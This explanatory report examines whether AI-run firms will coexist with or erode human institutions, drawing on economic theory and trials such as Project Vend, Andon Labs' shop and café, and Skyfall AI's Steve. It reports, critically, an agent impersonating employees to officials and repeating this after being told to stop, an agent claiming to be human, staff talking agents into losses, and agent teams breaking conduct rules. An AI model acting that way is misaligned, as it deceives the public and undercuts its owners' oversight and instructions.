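# Whether competitive markets of AI-run firms will be compatible with human-run institutions or undermine them

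## What are AI-run firms, and which institutions might they undermine?

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI agents make the main decisions, whoever owns it and whether or not it employs people. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own, for example by buying, selling or negotiating. Such firms are new and mostly tiny. Around mid-2025, a startup called Andon Labs installed an AI-operated vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, and AI-run stores and cafés followed within a year (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). OpenAI has larger ambitions, and the last of its five stages of AI development is systems that can "function as entire entities" (Hadfield and Koh 2025, *An Economy of AI Agents*).

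AI-run firms would trade within institutions that people designed for their own use. A human-run institution is a company, market, court, regulator, bank or government whose decisions people make and can change. If AI-run firms became common, they might continue to work within these institutions or erode them.

### Four degrees of AI control

At the low end of the scale, software advises managers. OpenExecutive, an open-source program, gives the user a single AI executive backed by eight specialist agents, including equivalents of a chief operating officer and a general counsel. It can draw on company documents and remember earlier decisions. It cannot sign anything or accept responsibility, as TechRadar's *It allows workers to experiment with the same logic* points out, so a human must decide whether to act on its recommendations. A company that uses it is not an AI-run firm, although it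 comes fairly close if a manager approves every recommendation without reading it.

At the next level of automation, agents run whole departments while people still run the company. The usual examples are customer support and software development, and PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes both as work that AI already runs. A manager sets the targets and reviews the results, but perhaps no person reads individual complaints.

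Another kind of AI-run firm has an AI chief executive and human owners. In November 2026 the startup Skyfall AI launched Steve, a network of agents that runs three small digital businesses the company had bought. The agents behave somewhat like departments and have similar disputes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that a growth agent and an engineering agent kept handing each other the same website update, because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to make it. The system then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

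The owner keeps control of Steve through what Skyfall AI, in its launch announcement, calls a policy engine. Before an action runs, this software compares it with an ordered list of rules, looking at the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. Four results are possible: the action runs, it runs and the owner gets a notice, it waits for the owner's approval, or the software blocks it. An owner could, for instance, let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and hold anything larger for approval. (This is the company's own account of its product.)

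The most extreme kind of AI-run firm would have no human employees, directors or owners. Andon Labs' profile on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator (Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*) advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that human supervision provides a mirage. The closest legal equivalent is an Argentine bill, which President Javier Milei announced in June 2026 as a charter for "non-human corporations". The bill's "automated company", however, must have a human administrator who oversees its operations, and the company is liable for damage its AI causes, according to CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. Stanciuc (2026), *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that it also needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. The Senate took up the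 bill in committee again in August after it had stalled, according to Ybarra (2026), *Senado*.

### Deciding, owning and answering for it

The scale above measures only who makes the decisions. Ownership and legal responsibility are separate, and they can change at different rates. Shareholders of large companies already own firms whose daily decisions they never see. With Steve, the AI makes most of the decisions, Skyfall AI owns the businesses, and legal responsibility still falls on a person or a company.

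Company law has long assumed that people run companies. A company is a legal person with its own assets, but the people who administer it owe it duties of diligence and loyalty and answer for their decisions. iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* points out that someone wrongly refused credit by an AI-run company needs to know whom to sue, and has little use for a technical account of the algorithm. Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations are involved. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that one organisation may own the model that carries out a task while another holds the records needed to defend the result. For example, a shop might rent a purchasing agent from a supplier that built it on an AI laboratory's model, and the agent might then break a contract through a decision the shop's owner never saw.

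Hadfield and Koh see problems with simply holding the owner liable for an AI agent's actions. Few legal regimes hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and ordinary agency law limits an employer's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. The limits of that authority are hard to determine when the agent's only instruction was "go make $1 million". Hadfield and Koh also discuss alternatives, including legal personhood for the agents themselves.

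The underlying issue is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to act in your interest when you cannot fully observe what they do. Owners face it with managers, and managers face it with staff. The corresponding term in AI is alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its owner, its user or people in general want. Hadfield and Koh treat the two as closely related, since no contract can list every contingency and no designer can specify a reward that covers every situation an AI agent will meet. But an employer knows roughly what a lazy employee wants, while an AI agent need not have any taste for leisure, and training leaves its goals opaque, so its owner may not know what it is pursuing. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code went on to suggest that a user with marital troubles hire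 an assassin.

It also matters whose wishes the system follows. An agent that served its owner perfectly might hide income from the tax office or fix prices with a competitor if the owner wanted it to. So solving the owner's principal-agent problem would not by itself protect anyone else.

### Why there are firms at all

How large AI-run firms grow, and how many there are, depends on why companies use managers if prices coordinate production so well, a question the economist Ronald Coase took up in the 1930s. Prices coordinate production between companies, but inside a company, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager tells him to.

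The explanation that Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, gave is that using the market costs something. A buyer has to find out what the prices are and then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. In a later article, which San José State University quotes in its notes on him, Coase listed the steps: find a partner, bargain, draw up the contract, inspect whether the other side keeps to it. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, in which an employee agrees, for pay, to follow directions within certain limits. (Steve's policy engine does a similar job. It states the limits and leaves the details open.)

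But directing people also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows because overstretched managers make more mistakes and put resources in the wrong places. So a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it.

AI changes both the cost of organising transactions within a firm and the cost of making them on the market. Suppose the *n*th transaction costs *n* dollars to organise internally and any transaction costs $100 on the market, so the firm stops at 100 internal transactions. If AI halved the market cost to $50 and internal costs stayed the same, the firm would stop at 50.

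- If AI also cuts internal costs by a quarter, the firm shrinks to about 67 transactions.
- If AI cuts internal costs by three quarters, the firm grows to 200.

Coase noted in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of managing a firm. The telephone, for example, would make firms smaller if it reduced the first cost more than the second.

Recent writers are divided in the same way. *Going Headless?* (2026) looks at companies that sell complete AI products to a single profession, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the bundle because combining the parts themselves cost more than the seller's premium. Agents can now combine them cheaply, so customers will pay only for the parts that are hard for agents to assemble, and the bundling firm shrinks. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) claims more broadly that automating search, contracting, monitoring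 and settlement shifts the boundary between firm and market, but it does not specify the direction. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds a second variable, the rate at which knowledge decays, which interacts with the cost of coordination.

Hadfield and Koh lean towards expecting AI-run firms to be large. They think human limits keep today's firms from growing without bound, since people communicate slowly, know more than they can tell, and dislike work. AI agents can pass on information almost instantly, and copies of one agent can all use what any of them has learned. Hadfield and Koh point to a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which falling organisational costs quite suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few that operate across a vast range of industries. The size of future AI-run firms remains uncertain because nobody has measured whether the cost of organising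 work within firms is falling faster than the cost of trading between them. Size matters for oversight because a regulator can easily find a few giant firms but may not dare to close one. If there were a million tiny firms instead, it could close any of them but would struggle to monitor them all.

Rules also affect how large firms become. Coase noted that a sales tax applies to market exchanges but not to the same exchanges inside a firm, which encourages firms to grow. An AI-run firm with very low internal costs could bring many more of these exchanges in-house than a human-run firm could.

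### What people stand to lose

The institutions at stake do different jobs:

- Human-run companies pay wages and profits, and give some of the people in them a say over what gets made.
- Product markets tell producers, through prices, what buyers want.
- Labour markets turn a person's time into a claim on goods. For most adults this is the main claim they have.
- Banks keep savings and decide which ventures get credit.
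- Courts enforce property and contracts, and give an injured person somewhere to go.
- Regulators use licences, approvals, disclosure rules and fines where markets alone do harm.
- Tax systems move part of what everyone earns to public services, to pensions and to the state itself.

Many human-run institutions depend on knowing who they are dealing with. Firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and credit rating agencies could not work without legal identities. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents have no equivalent, so these institutions lack something they need even before AI-run firms start to compete with them.

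This section distinguishes three outcomes. In coexistence, AI-run firms operate under rules that people set and enforce, and people keep a share of what is produced. In displacement, AI-run firms take over the functions of human-run institutions by outcompeting them. In capture, human-run institutions survive in form but serve the interests of AI-run firms. For example, under coexistence, an AI-run supplier that breaks a contract pays the damages a commercial court orders. Under displacement, the court has no cases because the firms settle all their disputes through their own automated arbitration. Under capture, the court hears as many cases as before but applies statutes that the firms secured through lobbying.

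One test of whether AI-run firms have undermined human-run institutions is whether people can still set and enforce the rules, claim a share of output, and change or close a firm. The test depends on what would happen if they tried. A minister with the legal power to shut down an AI-run grid operator cannot really use it if doing so would cut power across the country. People could also keep one of these abilities and lose the others. For example, a population could live comfortably on dividends from firms it could neither regulate nor close, but its income would last only as long as the firms kept paying.

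By this test, it is ordinary competition when a human-run bakery fails because it lost its customers to an AI-run one. Even if every human-run company disappeared, that would be compatible with coexistence as long as people owned or taxed the new firms and the courts could still bind them. Steve passes easily today, since its owner sets the goals and permissions, takes the revenue and can switch it off. But its policy engine applies rules "learnt over time" as well as the owner's, and the system rewrites parts of its own code. Skyfall AI says that such changes must stay within the owner's limits, though it is less clear how well an owner could check that in a much larger business.

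### Which state lasts

An economy could pass the test in its first decade and fail it in its fifth. In a competitive equilibrium, buyers in every market want exactly what sellers offer at the current prices, and no firm or buyer gains by changing its choice. Under standard assumptions, such an equilibrium is efficient in the narrow sense that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so even an economy in which one owner gets nearly everything can be efficient. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if a small number of slightly different firms or machines cannot invade it by growing faster.

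An equilibrium need not be stable in this second sense. Suppose that AI-run firms pay part of their earnings to human owners and grow by 10% a year, while one firm, starting with 1% of all capital, pays out nothing and grows by 20%. Every market may clear every day, and customers may notice no difference, but after about 53 years that firm would hold half the capital. This would happen only if human-run institutions failed to act for half a century. Many things could interrupt the firm's growth, such as a tax on retained profits, owners who insist on dividends, or a regulator that closes the firm.

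Those institutions also face selection, however. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harre (2025) proposes a framework in which selection works on several levels of organisation at once, so that the rules evolve along with the firms they govern. If AI-run firms can move to wherever the rules are lightest, a government with stricter rules may lose the firms, the revenue and eventually the will to keep those rules. Argentina is a small real example of a government trying to attract such firms. According to CNA, a representative of the president's spokesperson told reporters that the bill aims to make the country an attractive jurisdiction for automated companies, and a law professor who studies AI thought that a welcoming environment could bring it a "huge competitive advantage". As of July 2026, no company had committed to an investment connected to the bill.

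## How well can AI systems run a business today?

By November 2026, AI agents had run a few office vending machines, a gift shop, a café and three small digital businesses. They could find suppliers, hire staff and obtain permits, but they lost track of orders they had placed and gave money to customers who asked for it. The gift shop and the café had not yet made a profit when reporters last checked. The better results come from companies that helped build the agents, and none of the trials has a reported comparison with a similar business run by a human.

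### The vending machines at Anthropic

The best documented trial is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs put a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and named it Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, which told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging system.

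Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office. Claudius lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic concluded of that phase that "we would not hire Claudius". The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

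The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. The company switched to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5) and opened machines in New York and London, and a second one in San Francisco. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser, and collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic does not say whether its profit figures count staff time or the cost of running the models.

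Anthropic made many of these changes at once, so it is hard to tell which helped most. The company credits much of the improvement to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions made it check both before replying, which led to higher prices and longer waits that were more realistic. Anthropic also admits that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so some of the improvement may have come from customers pushing less hard.

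Adding a boss did less. Anthropic made a second agent, called Seymour Cash, chief executive, with the power to set targets and approve spending. Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 but understated the amount still to be earned by about $64. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop an item's full price, while a discount cost only part of it. Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

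Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. This matters for larger AI-run firms, whose owners might use one agent to supervise another. If both are copies of one model, the supervisor may approve the very mistakes the worker tends to make. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods. It was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

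The most serious weakness was that people could talk the agents into things:

- An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of January's onions in advance. Both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead, at $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, until a colleague told them that a US law of 1958 bans onion futures.
- After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.
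- During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence to be passing on the votes of a whole department. Claudius believed it and ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive.

*Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) reports that a machine Anthropic and Andon Labs put in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom was also "quickly manipulated". Anthropic suspects that because developers train these models to be helpful, the models made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Colleagues playing pranks are a harsher test than most shops face, since few customers spend months looking for weaknesses. But a competitor or professional fraudster would have more to gain than a laugh and a free snack, and would not get bored.

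### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs then moved from vending machines to premises with human staff. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet* reports that Luna received $100,000, internet access, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. The lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), so the full $100,000 would cover about 13 months' rent.

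Within five minutes, Luna had set up profiles on three job sites and posted a job description. About a hundred people applied, and it interviewed 20 of them by video call for between 5 and 15 minutes each, doing most of the talking. It did not volunteer that it was an AI, although it said so when an applicant asked why its camera was off. Vedomosti reports that many applicants believed to the end that they were talking to a person.

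In April, Luna, an AI agent managing a shop in San Francisco, predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that its founders thought this unlikely, and also mentioned trouble with staff schedules and large unnecessary orders. Dagens PS reported in August that the shop had sales but no profit. In September, t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) still described it as loss-making, though with contented employees.

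In August Luna became known as the first AI to fire a person. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Dagens PS reports that Luna had given warnings and offered extra training, but took no formal action for months. Then Andon Labs asked it to find its own rules and judge whether the worker still suited the job. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, said a human manager would probably have fired the worker much earlier. The episode is better evidence that AI managers need reminding of their own rules than that they are harsh.

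### A café in Stockholm

The café has the most complete financial record of any Andon Labs business, though the figures come from several outlets and are not fully consistent. It opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. In May, an Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a starting budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, which any new café would face.

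Mona, an AI running a café in Stockholm, handled the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It was worse at the repetitive work that followed. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' own post (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

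Hanna Petersson, who works on Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the repeated orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When the record of an old order drops out of the window, Mona no longer has access to it. Luna's lost attendance policy looks like the same kind of problem. Better record-keeping should help with such problems, just as Claudius did better once it could always see what it had paid for its stock. But better records would not have prevented Mona from overlooking that eggs need a stove.

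Later in the year, Andon Labs replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which focused more on costs and began to cut orders. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports, without naming a source, that the business spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 while Gemini ran it. If those figures and the original budget are all correct, somebody must have put in roughly another $8,000 or left bills unpaid.

Mona seems to have cut food orders too far. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, Mona noticed over the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food altogether. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista described office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, asking for food and leaving. Kenh14's account is second-hand and dates the start of the experiment to June, two months late, so its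 details call for some caution. Mona had reduced the waste it could see in its records, but a sales log would not show the customers who left without buying anything. Seymour Cash had made a similar mistake when it cut discounts and let refunds climb.

In its first weeks the café attracted between 50 and 80 curious customers a day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. By November it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days the tokens Mona used cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text. Some of the fall in sales must be due to novelty wearing off, and an empty food counter probably contributed, but no one has separated the two effects.

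Comparing token costs with sales makes AI management look worse than it is. If a typical purchase is about $4, ten purchases a day bring in $40, so a $40 token bill would use up the day's revenue. A human café manager in Stockholm would cost several times that. On these numbers, the café's main problem is low sales, and a busy café could easily afford its AI manager.

### Identity checks and officials

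Many Swedish companies require customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity available to human managers but not to an AI like Mona. Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall because the supplier did not ask for BankID, rather than looking for the cheapest option. Identity rules written without AI-run firms in mind already make such firms pay more, a small example of the dependence on legal identity that Hadfield and Koh described.

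Mona also found a way round the rules, which is more worrying. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing again under a different colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. No one appears to have been harmed, and one agent's emails are weak evidence about AI-run firms in general. Still, Mona worked around a direct instruction from the owner, in a small business that its makers were watching closely. The onion contract was a different kind of failure, because Claudius and Cash did not know the law and dropped the plan once someone explained it.

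### What people still did

At both of Andon Labs' premises, people did the physical work and much of the managing. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic staff delivered the goods and stocked the fridges, and Claudius had to check with a human before buying anything because it had no access to a payment interface. Andon Labs is the legal employer in the shop and the café. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protection, and that Lukas Petersson claims only that the businesses have no human "decision-makers". Even that claim is overstated, given how Luna came to dismiss the late worker. Andon Labs also helps with permits, and Hanna Petersson said the company would have stepped in if Mona had offered poor wages.

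The baristas covered for Mona in less official ways. One told the news agency AFP that the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Another told the Swedish press that Mona would have found it very hard to cope without him there to fix things. The café's accounts don't include this work as a management cost, but a firm that relied on it for long would probably have to pay for it or lose its staff.

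In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day on matters such as pricing, stock and schedules, mostly without human input, and takes problems like broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board". The post responds to a critic who had asked for logs showing which decisions were Luna's and which were human. A full log would be much better evidence than Luna's summary, particularly because Luna forgot its own attendance rules.

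The losses are also hard to interpret. Andon Labs regards the café as a way to find out how AI agents fail, not as a commercial venture, so it has reason to let mistakes continue that an ordinary owner would correct. New cafés also often lose money under human managers. But few cafés could survive for long on fewer than ten sales a day unless the owner kept them open for the data. These businesses have not yet had to cover their costs from sales, as firms in a competitive market must.

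### Three businesses run by Steve

Steve, Skyfall AI's network of agents, is the closest thing so far to a commercial test. Its results are the most favourable, but they all come from Skyfall AI. The company shared them with Stanciuc, who reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7% at one of the three acquired businesses and was 3% below its level at purchase at another. The third was too new to judge. In its own announcement, Skyfall AI describes the business with lower revenue more favourably, saying that revenue had "stabilized" after five years of decline and that new customers were arriving.

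In July, before it had bought anything, the company set a goal of doubling a small business's revenue within six months, PYMNTS reported. Of the two businesses with results, one has already more than doubled its revenue and the other is far from doing so.

It is hard to know how much of the growth to credit to the agents. Skyfall AI measured the growth over "the last quarter" but had run the first two businesses on Steve for "over two months", so part of the rise may have come before Steve took charge. A change of owner can also lift sales if the new owner has money and attention that the old one lacked. The size of the gain is unclear too, since a 127.7% rise could take a business from $1,000 a month to $2,277 or from $100,000 to $227,700. Higher revenue does not necessarily mean higher profit, because a firm can increase sales by spending more on advertising.

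The 3% fall in the second business's revenue is hard to interpret without a comparison. If revenue had been falling by 1% a month before the sale, it would have dropped by 2% or 3% after two or three more months under the old management, so Steve would have made little difference. If it had been falling by 5% a month, Steve has slowed the decline considerably. Telling these cases apart would require the earlier rate of decline or results from a similar business that Steve did not run.

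Steve's work suits an AI agent better than Mona's. Running a digital business doesn't require reordering bread or understanding a kitchen, and it produces quick, countable feedback. Skyfall AI reports that Steve tried several versions of its emails to subscribers, compared the responses and adopted the best. Steve also forecasts the result of a proposed action, compares the forecast with what happens and adjusts its model of the business. Mona had no such quick feedback on the customers who walked out. Success with online software therefore would not show that an agent could run a shop, and the café's troubles give little reason to expect Steve to fail.

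Skyfall AI's plan in July also relied on people. Besides the owner's approvals, it left people to sign the purchase documents, set up the banking and file taxes. The company had 25 staff that month, according to The Logic, and most of its research team was in Toronto. Many of the staff presumably build Steve rather than run the three businesses, but the announcement does not include the hours they spend on either. If engineers repair the agents whenever something goes wrong, an outside owner who rented Steve might get worse results.

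### Simulated businesses

Simulations allow a comparison that the real trials lack, because researchers can give the same business to different models and to people. Before it bought real companies, Skyfall AI built a simulator called Mini Amusement Parks, in which the player runs a theme park. Stanciuc reports that human players ran the park several times better than the leading language-model agents. Skyfall AI published this result in late 2025, so it does not cover models released since. The company also stands to benefit from the result, because it markets Steve as a way past the limits of language models.

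Andon Labs' Vending-Bench tests how well a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic says such simulations "only get you so far" and gives this as one reason for Project Vend, in which it worked with Andon Labs on real machines.

The real trials suggest that a simulation is likely to miss problems its designers did not anticipate. The designers decide in advance which suppliers exist and how customers respond to prices. They would have had to think of a supplier that demands BankID, a kitchen with no stove, an employee who invents the result of a vote, and a barista who quits over messages sent at night. A high score in a simulation shows that a model can keep track of stock, prices and cash over a long period, which is necessary for running a business and which Mona often could not do. It is weak evidence of how the model would cope with a person trying to cheat it.

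### AI-run firms and people who use AI

Much of the success of small companies built on AI comes from firms that people still run. A founder with no employees might sell $1 million of software a year, with AI agents writing the code and answering customers. If she chooses the product, sets the prices and decides what to do when sales drop, she still runs the firm. Her revenue shows how much one person can do with AI. It could even be evidence against AI's ability to run a firm, if her judgement explains why she succeeds while many people with the same tools sell nothing.

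Outsiders cannot always tell whether a firm is run by AI or by a person using AI, because a founder may be approving her agents' suggestions unread. Conversely, Andon Labs' businesses are labeled AI-run, but people prompt the agents and carry out the agents' most serious decisions. Counting companies with few employees or high revenue per person does not distinguish the two kinds of firm. That would require knowing which decisions people made and what would have happened if they had stopped making them.

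Skyfall AI could collect that kind of evidence with its next investment, a planned $2 million for five more startups that Steve will run. It could instead pick ten similar companies, randomly assign five to Steve, leave the other five with human managers, and publish all ten companies' profits along with a log of every human intervention. A comparison of ten companies could detect only a large difference, but no one can measure even that today.

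## Would AI-run firms drive out firms run by people?

AI-run firms would drive out human-run ones if they grew faster for many years and existing companies failed to copy whatever made them faster. The loss-making shop and café show little sign of such growth so far. Copying looks fairly easy for established companies, because they can rent the same models. Human management is therefore more likely to disappear inside existing companies than because those companies go bankrupt. A company would keep its name, licences and shareholders while AI agents took over more and more of its decisions.

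### The claimed advantages

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes an ambitious case for AI-run firms. He assumes AI that can do nearly anything a person can, and is only "25% sure" that his picture is roughly right. No fully automated firm exists, but researchers can partly test his claims with today's agents.

The simplest advantage of AI-run firms is cheap labour. Patel expects a role to cost only the computing power the AI uses, so an extra copy of a star engineer would cost pennies. The total bill could still be high, because he also thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing power for an AI chief executive. A firm's savings depend on how much of its budget goes on work that AI can do. If AI did office work at a tenth of the human cost, a supermarket that spends 10% of its budget on office work would cut its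 total costs by 9%, while a software company that spends 70% would cut them by 63%. Human-run rivals might survive against the supermarket but probably not against the software company.

AI agents are also fast. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that an agent can run many negotiations at once, for months, because this uses compute rather than a person's working time. It could start negotiating for a holiday rental a year and a half ahead. But a firm can move only as fast as the slowest party it depends on. Mona, for example, still had to meet the bakery's deadline.

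The advantage human firms are least able to match is AI firms' ability to copy their workers. A company cannot duplicate an excellent human manager. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who thinks this is why successful corporations do not multiply and take over every market. An AI firm could copy a manager or a whole team that works well together. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers.

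But copies share their faults, as Claudius and its AI boss did. Hadfield and Koh warn that mistakes by copies of one agent do not average out, and they cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. If a chain of 100 shops has 100 different managers, each with a 1% chance per year of making a ruinous mistake, it loses about one shop a year. If the managers are copies that all make the same mistake at once, the chain loses nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of losing every shop. The average loss is the same, but the copies could bankrupt the chain in a single year.

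Patel also claims that a company of copies would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, since every copy would follow one plan. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested something close to this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026). They gave 12 tasks both to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten of the tasks were to write a business proposal in a situation where a US federal agency had taken action against a real company. The other two were to write software, such as a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

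On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse at following the model developer's published rules of conduct. For a plan to sell more painkillers, single agents scored 5.16 out of 7 on conduct and teams scored 3.42. Agents that worked on a narrow part of the problem overlooked the wider constraints. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

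A language model did most of the grading, although human raters who checked 74 of the proposals found the same gap. The business scores measure how good a proposal looks, and no one carried the proposals out. Shen and colleagues compared teams to single agents, not to human consultants, so the result gives no direct evidence that AI-run firms would beat human-run ones. It does count against the idea that a firm made up of well-behaved copies will behave well. Breaking rules could help such a firm win customers until a regulator noticed.

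Patel also imagines a central AI that absorbs whatever its copies learn, so that nothing is lost when an employee leaves. Today's agents are a long way from this, since Mona could not keep track of its own orders. An AI-run firm can also lose knowledge in a way a human-run firm does not, because its model can be replaced without a handover. When Andon Labs changed the model behind Mona, the café in effect got a new manager with different habits, and the old one could not stay on to train it.

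In the longer run, learning may matter more than the other advantages. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents produce training data as they work, the data improve the agents, and every copy in the firm gets the improvement. A firm that started ahead could then keep widening its lead. This depends on the firm keeping the data to itself. If it rents its agents and the supplier trains on their work, competitors will soon rent the improved version too.

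### How a growth advantage adds up

If one type of firm grows faster than another, its share of the market rises, slowly at first. This selection does not require hostile intent.

Suppose that AI-run firms start with 1% of a market's sales and grow by 20% a year, while human-run firms grow by 5%. At the start, human-run firms sell 99 times as much. That ratio shrinks by a factor of 1.20/1.05 each year, so the two groups have equal sales after ln(99)/ln(1.20/1.05) years, which is about 34. If the AI-run firms grew by 60% a year, this would take about 11 years.

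The market share of AI-run firms stays low for most of that time. In the slower case, it is about 4% after 10 years and 13% after 20, but it rises from 36% to 68% between years 30 and 40. A government that waited to make rules until these firms held a quarter of the market would have used up most of the time it had to act.

Human-run firms can also lose market share without being driven out. In this example they keep growing by 5% a year, so after 34 years they sell over five times as much as at the start. They shrink only if customers' total spending limits everyone's growth. If the whole market can grow by just 5% a year, human-run firms' sales start to fall once AI-run firms have a quarter of the market, after about 24 years.

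Both growth rates would have to last for decades, and no AI-run firm has a record longer than a few months. Steve's best business more than doubled its monthly revenue, but a firm that wins its first 1% of a market from the least satisfied customers will find the next 10% harder to win.

### New entrants and converted companies

The calculation changes a great deal once existing firms react. They could use AI tools while people still make the decisions, which narrows the growth gap. Or they could convert by handing decisions to AI agents while keeping their names and owners. In the table, newcomers start from the same 1% and grow by 20% a year unless another rate is given.

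| What existing firms do | Time until AI-run firms have half the market |
|---|---|
| Keep growing by 5% | 34 years |
| Keep growing by 5%, while newcomers grow by 60% | 11 years |
| Use AI tools to grow by 15% from year 10, with people in charge | 87 years |
| Use AI tools to grow by 20% from year 10, with people in charge | Never (the newcomers stay just under 4%) |
| Convert 5% of the remaining human-run business each year, which then grows by 20% | 8 years |
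| Convert 5% a year, with no gain in growth | 12 to 13 years |

Copying can therefore protect human-run firms or quickly end them, depending on whether people still make the decisions. In the 8-year case, newcomers have only about 2% of the market when AI-run firms reach half, and existing companies that switched to AI management make up nearly all the rest of that half. Conversion is quick because no tiny firm has to grow first. It can happen even if AI managers are no better than human ones, as long as owners think they are better or want to save on salaries.

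Established companies have reasons to adopt AI early. If AI makes it cheap to build a product, a company with millions of customers can copy a start-up's product before the start-up has found any. Larger firms already use AI more. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cites a US Census survey in which about 18% of businesses, with about 32% of employees, used AI around the start of 2026. These figures include businesses that are far from being run by AI, such as a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot.

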